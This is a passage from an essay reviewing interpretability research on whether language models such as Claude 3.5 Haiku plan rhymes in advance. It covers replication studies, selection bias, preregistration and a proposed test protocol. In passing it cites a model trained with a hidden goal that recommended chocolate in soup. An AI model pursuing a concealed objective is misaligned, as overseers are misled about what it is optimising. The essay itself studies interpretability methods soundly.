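| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the other ten models, replacing the state at the newline never switched more than 7% of the lines.

These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each. When Ma and Rui changed one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, the best layer gave a rate of 63%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 78%. The exact rate is uncertain, but the contrast with the other models is too large to be sampling error. They also found that replacing the state at the last word stopped working at around layer 30, where replacing it at the newline began to work. The model evidently copies the rhyme from the last word to the newline. Five attention heads, each a part of an attention layer, accounted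 for most of this transfer.

Two teams using different prompts and methods have therefore found a rhyme held at the newline in the same model. This is good evidence that what Lindsey and colleagues reported is not peculiar to Claude or to their transcoder, and equally good evidence that most models don't work this way. Size alone can't explain the difference, because the Llama model in the table is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

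Ma and Rui also tested whether the model represents the rhyme at the newline, regardless of whether it uses that information. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the last word of the second line from the model's state at the newline, and compared it with a probe on the first token of that line. In the largest model of each family, the newline probe was clearly more accurate. Among the Gemma-3 models, its advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest to 38 in the largest. Yet the largest Qwen and Llama models made almost no use of this information, so the prediction that models use the early representation held only in the Gemma-3 family.

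Evidence from Gemma2 9B suggests that the line break holds more than a record of how the first line sounded. Maar and colleagues found a feature that is active on words rhyming with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, it was systematically active on the newline after the first line, when a rhyme was still due, but not on the newline after the second. A record of sound should appear in both places, since both lines end with the same sound. Nobody has reported the same check for "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

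### Smaller models

In the most recent study, published in September 2026, Jacopin found mostly negative results at the newline. He tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and registered his main criteria before the runs. In one experiment, he injected a word such as "around" at the newline and let the model write the whole line. In a Gemma model, the injected word became the *first* word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not change to match it. One typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out."

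Claude 3.5 Haiku responded very differently to a similar injection, ending 73% of its lines with "green". Jacopin's result shows that the experiment on Haiku could easily have failed, since a model can output an injected word immediately. The comparison isn't exact, because he had no attribution graphs for these models and chose features by the words they promote as output. Such features are more likely to produce a word immediately.

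He therefore ran a second experiment without features. He took pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, and swapped their whole states at the newline after that line. The fourth line switched to the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the swap, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two newline states did differ, so they contained some information about the preceding word, but like most of the models that Ma and Rui tested, this one didn't use that information to choose the rhyme.

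*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, given the carrot line from the original prompt, continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Suppressing the "habit" features did not change the words leading up to the rhyme, and the paper's working hypothesis is that the model improvised. This is only one poem, but the result agrees with what Jacopin found in a model of the same size and family.

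### The words before the rhyme

None of these experiments at the newline shows whether a planned rhyme shapes the rest of the line. Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme, and their prompts supplied the first few words of the second line.

Maar and colleagues tested this by taking second lines that a model had written, deleting the first line and the last word, and asking the model to supply a new last word. For example, they might give it "And stood for years, enduring every", which had originally ended in "trick" to rhyme with "brick". If the model had written those words to prepare for the rhyme, it should choose a word in the same rhyme family more often than chance, even without the first line to rhyme with. All the models did so, and lines written under steering toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

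A shared subject could produce some of this effect without planning. A first line ending in "night" is probably about the dark, so the second line may suggest "light" whether or not the model prepared for it. The steered lines weaken this objection, because the subject of the first line stays the same while the rhyme changes, but they don't rule it out. A vector averaged over lines that end in "night" and "light" may encode a subject as well as a sound.

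Hanna and Ameisen reached the opposite conclusion about five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a representation as planning only if it causes the model both to produce a particular later word or concept (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). In their example, a model already represents "Austin" when it reads "The capital of Texas". The model is planning backward only if that representation also makes it write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

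They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, they then suppressed the features for the rhyme's sound and boosted those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. To test backward planning, they removed the last word from the original and steered second lines and had the model finish each one with steering still on. It reached the new rhyme equally often from both, so the words that steering had changed in the middle of the line did not make the new rhyme more likely.

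The two papers conflict directly here, because Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models, including the 8B and 14B sizes, and report backward planning in all of them. Their definitions are almost the same, so the difference probably lies in the measurements. Maar and colleagues count any preference for the right rhyme above chance, however slight. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while they compared the two lines, and strong steering towards the new rhyme could hide a small contribution from the words before it. Applying both measures to the same lines would show which explanation is right.

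The two papers agree more closely about when the rhyme begins to matter. In the Qwen circuits, the model starts the second line with little planning. Later, features that mark the approaching end of the line become active and make the model attend back to the first line, which brings in the rhyme sound. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted these features early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words too soon. In four couplets, Maar and colleagues traced most of the effect of steering Gemma2 9B to two attention heads that usually influence the wording only towards the end of the line.

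Both sets of results are consistent with some planning over short distances. In a minority of the circuits from Qwen-3 14B, a feature for a specific word was active before the model wrote that word and seemed to promote a whole phrase. For example, a feature for "night" seemed to promote "in the night". The best evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares for its rhyme, the change from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit", also concerns only the last few words of the line, so it is much better evidence of planning a phrase than of planning a whole line.

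The Qwen circuits also resemble what Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Haiku. Their guess was apparently wrong about the carrot couplet, but it described other language models fairly well.

### A sound or a word

Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, but most of the later evidence concerns sounds. Maar and colleagues steered models between rhyme families, and Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen models often represent the sound in parts, with one feature for the vowel and another for the final consonant. A model that represents only the ending "-ight" has a constraint on the line's last word but not a specific word.

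Maar and colleagues also tried to steer towards single words. They gave two models a first line ending in "tight" and tried to make the second line end in "night" rather than "light", or the reverse. Steering changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, a weaker effect than steering between rhyme families. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models, and that it might work better in a model like Haiku. That is reasonable, but the original claim about planned words still has much less support from other models than the claim about rhyme.

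### Whether the graphs invent plans

When Lindsey and colleagues published, nobody had measured how often their method shows planned words in a model that doesn't plan. Hanna and Ameisen's study comes close to measuring this, though that wasn't its aim. They built attribution graphs for up to 100 rhyming couplets per model, using a version of the method that Ameisen had helped to develop. If the method, or the people reading the graphs, tended to find planned words everywhere, the team would probably have found them in Qwen. They concluded that most of the circuits retrieve the rhyme late.

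Ma and Rui's work, which used no transcoders, partly checks that conclusion. They found that Qwen models of every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters make almost no use of a rhyme at the newline, so both methods give a negative answer for the same family of models. This agreement suggests that the transcoder method's false-alarm rate is fairly low, which strengthens the original finding more than another positive result would have. It doesn't establish the rate for Haiku, because Hanna and Ameisen used a simpler kind of transcoder, trained separately for each layer, which may make different mistakes.

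### Independence, and the model nobody has retested

Two of the three papers share an author with the 2025 study. Ameisen works at Anthropic, and Hanna did his part of the research in the company's Fellows Program. Callum McDougall, who lists his affiliation as Google DeepMind, co-wrote both *What's the plan?* and the 2025 study. The two teams were in contact, and each team thanks members of the other in its paper.

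These connections matter less because the results did not all support the original claim. Ameisen had more reason than most to want planning confirmed, but his paper reports little planning in couplets. Maar and colleagues report that their newline experiments failed in most of their models. Ma and Rui, who are at Stanford, and Jacopin, who works at the French company Cosmic AI, were not authors of the 2025 study. The newline result in Gemma-3-27B therefore doesn't depend on anyone connected with Anthropic.

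None of these studies tested Claude 3.5 Haiku. Maar and colleagues write that outsiders can't reproduce the original findings because the model is proprietary and the method is complex and expensive. Jacopin wrote in September 2026 that nobody outside Anthropic had checked the steering experiment from end to end. Ameisen returned to rhyme planning in 2026, but with Qwen models.

The later studies could therefore do little to weaken the claim about Haiku. When a smaller model fails to plan, a defender of the claim can always reply that planning appears only at a larger scale, and Jacopin describes his results as a boundary condition, not a refutation. The studies did severely test the broader idea that language models in general hold their rhymes at the newline, and most of the models failed. To test the claim about Haiku as severely, somebody with access to its internal state would have to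 repeat the experiments on new couplets.

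## Selected cases and unrecorded expectations

The evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes comes from poems that Anthropic's own researchers chose. A critic could accuse them of looking at many behaviours, publishing the striking ones, and claiming afterwards that they had expected the opposite. Lindsey and colleagues concede much of this, explaining how they chose their cases and saying that they did not formally preregister their hypotheses. They are honest about these limitations, but disclosing them doesn't reduce the bias.

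### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they highlight are all successes, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by the limits of their tools.

The method works badly on prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, on long chains of internal reasoning, on obscure names, and on behaviour that doesn't depend on a single token. A couplet about a rabbit avoids these problems because it is short, uses ordinary words, and has a last word that is the obvious place to start tracing. Researchers might well choose such a prompt whatever they expected to find.

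Even this innocent kind of selection can mislead. As an invented example, suppose a model plans in 20 of 100 prompts. Suppose also that planned words are easy to recognise, so graphs give satisfying insight into 60% of those 20 prompts but only 15% of the other 80. The researchers would understand 12 prompts of each kind, about a quarter of the total. Planning would occur in half of the prompts they understood, but in only a fifth of all 100.

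Lindsey and colleagues offer their cases as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context. In their limitations section, they write that planning in poems is probably more widespread than their examples, but that they don't intend to claim this. Their summary at the start of the paper is less careful: "Before beginning to write each line, the model identifies potential rhyming words". "Each line" implies that the model always does this, which conflicts with their footnote reporting planned-word features in only about half of the poems.

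### The defence of looking without a hypothesis

Under the heading "Unexpected Discoveries", Lindsey and colleagues list three cases where the overall mechanism surprised them: the planning features in the poem, the model with a hidden goal, and addition. The surprises in the addition case included how the model stores intermediate sums and how widely it reuses its arithmetic. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active on a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the minute an observation ended.

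The researchers add that even if they had guessed the broad mechanism correctly, they would not have known many of its details. Had they guessed that "rabbit" features influence the next line, they still would not have guessed that they do so through features for a comparison ending in a noun. They also warn that researchers who look for one mechanism and find it may overlook others. For example, the model with the hidden goal recommended chocolate in soup partly because of that goal and partly because of a separate habit of adding chocolate to recipes. A team looking only for the goal could have missed the habit.

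Lindsey and colleagues mainly argue that coming up with the right hypothesis will often be the hardest step, and they expect it to get harder as models become more capable. Training doesn't specify how a model should do a task, so a model may develop mechanisms that nobody anticipates. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues wanted to examine the model without first deciding which hypotheses to check. Once researchers have the right hypothesis, they can often test it with simpler tools, such as a linear probe.

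Wrong guesses also waste time. To probe for planned words, a team would have to collect many poems written by the model and train classifiers to predict their final words, then do similar work for every other mechanism it thought of. A graph takes more work at the outset, but Lindsey and colleagues say its overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. They accept that some details need no guessing, because a program can try every layer and token position.

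This is a good defence of exploration as a way of finding hypotheses, and later work supports it. Ma and Rui trained such a probe on couplets once the 2025 study had given them something to look for. But a hypothesis found this way still needs to be tested.

The defence also relies on a claim that nobody can now check. Lindsey and colleagues ask whether their case studies revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed in advance. Without preregistration or a blinded comparison, they say their "subjective answer is yes". Before opening the graph, they could have spent an afternoon asking a few colleagues to write down how they thought the model would rhyme "grab it". Readers would then have a written record of what people expected, and would not have to rely on the researchers' memory.

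### The arithmetic of selection

If a team studies $n$ cases, and each has a probability $f$ of producing a surprise that isn't real, the chance of at least one spurious surprise is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

Lindsey and colleagues present ten case studies, including the introductory one about Dallas, but the chance of a false surprise depends on how many they would have been willing to publish if the results had been striking. If each case independently has a 5% chance of producing a false surprise, the chance of at least one in 20 cases is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. With 40 cases, it rises to 87%. A surprise in one published case is therefore weak evidence by itself, even if the method seldom errs.

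Follow-up interventions reduce the risk because a spurious surprise must pass a second check. If it passes with probability $q$, the formula becomes $1 - (1 - fq)^n$. For 20 cases, the chance that at least one spurious surprise remains falls from 64% to about 10% if $q$ is 0.1, and to about 40% if $q$ is 0.5.

The value of $q$ depends on how independent the second check is. The interventions used the same transcoder as the graph, which would raise $q$, but an error in the transcoder would be unlikely to make the original model write sensible lines ending in "green". So in the carrot couplet, $q$ is probably low for the claim that information at the newline affects the ending. It is higher for the claim about the middle of the line, where the evidence is one altered continuation.

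Selecting cases does less damage to a claim that the model sometimes plans than to a claim about how often it plans. If the evidence for planning in the carrot couplet is sound, the model planned that couplet, however many other prompts the researchers discarded. A frequency estimated from hand-picked cases is unreliable even if the evidence in every case is sound. Selection can still undermine an existence claim, because a search through enough cases will eventually turn up one where weak evidence looks strong. The more cases the researchers searched, the stronger the evidence for the one they present has to be.

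### What happens when researchers commit in advance

The best evidence on how much selection can distort a literature comes from psychology. For a registered report, a journal decides whether to publish a study by reviewing its plan, before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported each paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

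Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports plausibly suffer less from selective publication, inflated false positive rates, or both. Alternatively, researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt, which would lower the share of positive results without any difference in honesty or care.

Parapsychology helps to separate these explanations. Much of its research looks for telepathy and similar effects that most scientists think don't exist, so better hypotheses are unlikely to explain the positive results in its ordinary papers. *Registered reports*, an analysis of early examples in that field, found that 28.4% of 232 tests in ordinary papers were statistically significant, compared with 8.4% of 131 tests in registered reports. The confidence interval for the second figure, 4.0% to 16.8%, includes the 5% expected by chance at the usual significance threshold.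 *Study preregistration*, which used a registry of parapsychology studies, found that 16% of preregistered hypotheses were supported, compared with 46.6% of others.

*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers reviewed registered reports alongside ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity. This counts against the common objection that committing in advance makes research dull.

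Preregistration records what a team plans to test, but judging whether a result is surprising also requires a record of what people expected. *Predict science to improve science* (DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt, 2019) proposes collecting forecasts of results before a study begins. Readers often say they knew a finding all along, and dated forecasts would show whether they did. Forecasts also make a null result more interesting if most people had predicted an effect.

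Social scientists now collect forecasts of study results on a public website. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses 53,298 forecasts from the site's first 100 projects. The average forecast predicted the actual effects quite well, though forecasters tended to expect larger effects than the studies found. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. In an earlier experiment by DellaVigna and Pope, the average forecast of 208 experts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts.

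If interpretability is similar, one team's surprise is a poor measure of how surprising a result is, however expert the team. The average of several independent guesses would be better. Evans and colleagues similarly treat surprise as relative to an audience whose expectations researchers could measure. The guess that Haiku improvises its rhymes reflected the expectations of one audience, the researchers who made the guess, and they did not measure those expectations.

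### Proposals for interpretability

These remedies don't transfer directly from psychology to interpretability. A small psychology experiment can mislead because its sample is noisy, whereas the graph of a given prompt is much the same each time. Errors in interpretability are more likely to come from the tool, the labels and the choice of analysis. Preregistration limits the choice of analysis, but a team can preregister a faulty tool, so the recent proposals also include controls.

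*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found "active" regions because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper recommends running interpretability methods on networks that lack the mechanism in question, such as copies with random weights. Sparse autoencoders, close relatives of transcoders, find apparently interpretable features even in transformers with random weights. So a recognisable "rabbit" feature is weaker evidence than it seems, although a random network would not write a sensible line ending in "rabbit".

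The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. By that standard, the first graph of the carrot poem did not need a control, but the conclusion that the model plans does.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) adds that researchers should test a finding's implications by independent means and use positive controls, cases where the effect is known to exist, to learn what their tests can detect. Controls also have to be fair comparisons. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), random circuits looked more stable than discovered ones only because the comparison mixed circuits of different sizes. At equal size, the discovered circuits were more stable. Even then, defensible changes to the analysis led it to locate the behaviour in a different part of the model in 27% of comparisons.

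The number of components is a further problem. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests that statisticians should develop corrections for validating circuits when researchers screen thousands of neurons, and the Haiku transcoder has 30 million features.

Some researchers already fix their predictions in advance, as Jacopin did for rhyme. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) fixed six predictions, each with a numerical threshold for success, before opening its held-out data, and reported the misses. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a frozen script opened each sealed test set once. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists predictions that passed, failed or could not be scored because an instrument had failed its own check. That third category would suit the poems in which the transcoder may lack a feature for the planned word.

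*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives the best reason for numerical thresholds, which is that without one, researchers can quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker version. The paper also credits three of its most useful results to predictions that clearly failed, so fixed thresholds can lead to real discoveries as well as prevent false ones.

Recording expectations in advance can take little work. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes an automated system that writes down which result would support or refute its hypothesis before each experiment. A team reading a graph could do the same in a few sentences.

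*Reproducibility* (2025), which argues that AI venues should require preregistration, reports that researchers say it can add stress and lengthen projects, though they recommend it overall. Others think it is pointless when an experiment takes seconds. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that quick experiments need it more, because a researcher can run them until one works. The paper would still allow exploration if researchers label it as such. That seems the right rule for attribution graphs, which a practised reader can scan in minutes.

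### A protocol for the rhyme case

Only someone with access to Haiku's internals could run the following test, which in practice means Anthropic or a partner. The numbers are suggestions.

Someone outside the team writes the first lines of 120 poems, half ending in words with many rhymes and half in words with few. The team uses 20 of them to choose its layers, intervention strengths and activity thresholds, and receives the other 100 only after publishing those choices. If planned words appeared in half of those 100, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 60%, which is far more informative than "about half" of an unstated number.

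**Scoring the representation.** For each first line, the unaltered model writes 500 second lines. A word is a candidate if it ends at least 5% of them and doesn't occur in the first line, since the model may represent a word from that line only because it has just read it. A program then checks whether a feature for any candidate is active at the newline position. The people who label the features don't know which poem each one came from. The candidates come from what the model writes, so nobody can pick a word because its feature happened to be active.

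To test whether the model uses the most common candidate it represents, the team sets that candidate's features to zero, rather than to a large negative value, and has the model write another 500 lines. It repeats this with equally large changes to 20 other features active at the newline. If the candidate's share of endings falls more than it does in any of the 20 comparisons, the result has a p-value of 1/21, just under 0.05. Chance would produce about five such results in 100 poems, so the team should require well over five, perhaps 20.

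To test whether the planned rhyme affects the middle of the line, judges read second lines without the first line or the last word, and choose whether the suppressed candidate or the word that most often replaced it fits better as the ending. They don't know which lines the model wrote under suppression. If the model only stores its rhyme and doesn't use it to write the middle of the line, suppression should not change their choices. The team should also suppress a feature for the subject of the poem, such as "carrot". If that changes the judges' choices just as much, the change from suppressing the rhyme is not evidence of planning.

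A network with random weights is too easy a control because it can't rhyme. The ideal control is a model that rhymes but had no incentive to plan. The "myopic" training that Wu and colleagues used would produce one, but it would have to be applied to a model large enough to write verse. It would be easier to run the method on Qwen3-32B, which makes almost no use of a rhyme at the newline, and on Gemma-3-27B, which does. Qwen would help to estimate how often the method identifies words as planned when they play no part in the rhyme, and Gemma would help to estimate how often it misses a rhyme that is there. Both models would need new transcoders. The team can also test Haiku itself by asking for an unrhymed second line after the same first lines. If "rabbit" is still active at the newline, it is probably a record of what the model has read.

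The team should also register what it will conclude from each combination of results:

| Candidates represented more often than in the controls | Suppression changes the ending | Suppression changes the middle | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not tested | Not tested | No evidence of planning |
| Yes | No | No | Representation without demonstrated use |
| Yes | Yes | No | Storage of the rhyme word |
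| Yes | Yes | Yes | Planning |

After the team publishes these rules and before it runs the model, at least ten researchers forecast the share of poems with represented candidates and the probability of each row in the table. The group should include people who doubt that models plan and some from outside interpretability. The team publicly posts the dated forecasts. If a researcher gives a row probability $p$, the penalty is $(1-p)^2$ if that row comes true and $p^2$ if it doesn't, so researchers do best by stating the probability they believe.

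Everyone in the field now knows about the rabbit example, so these forecasts can't show what researchers would have expected in early 2025. They can still record what people expect on open questions, such as whether Haiku plans in most couplets or only in those with few available rhymes.
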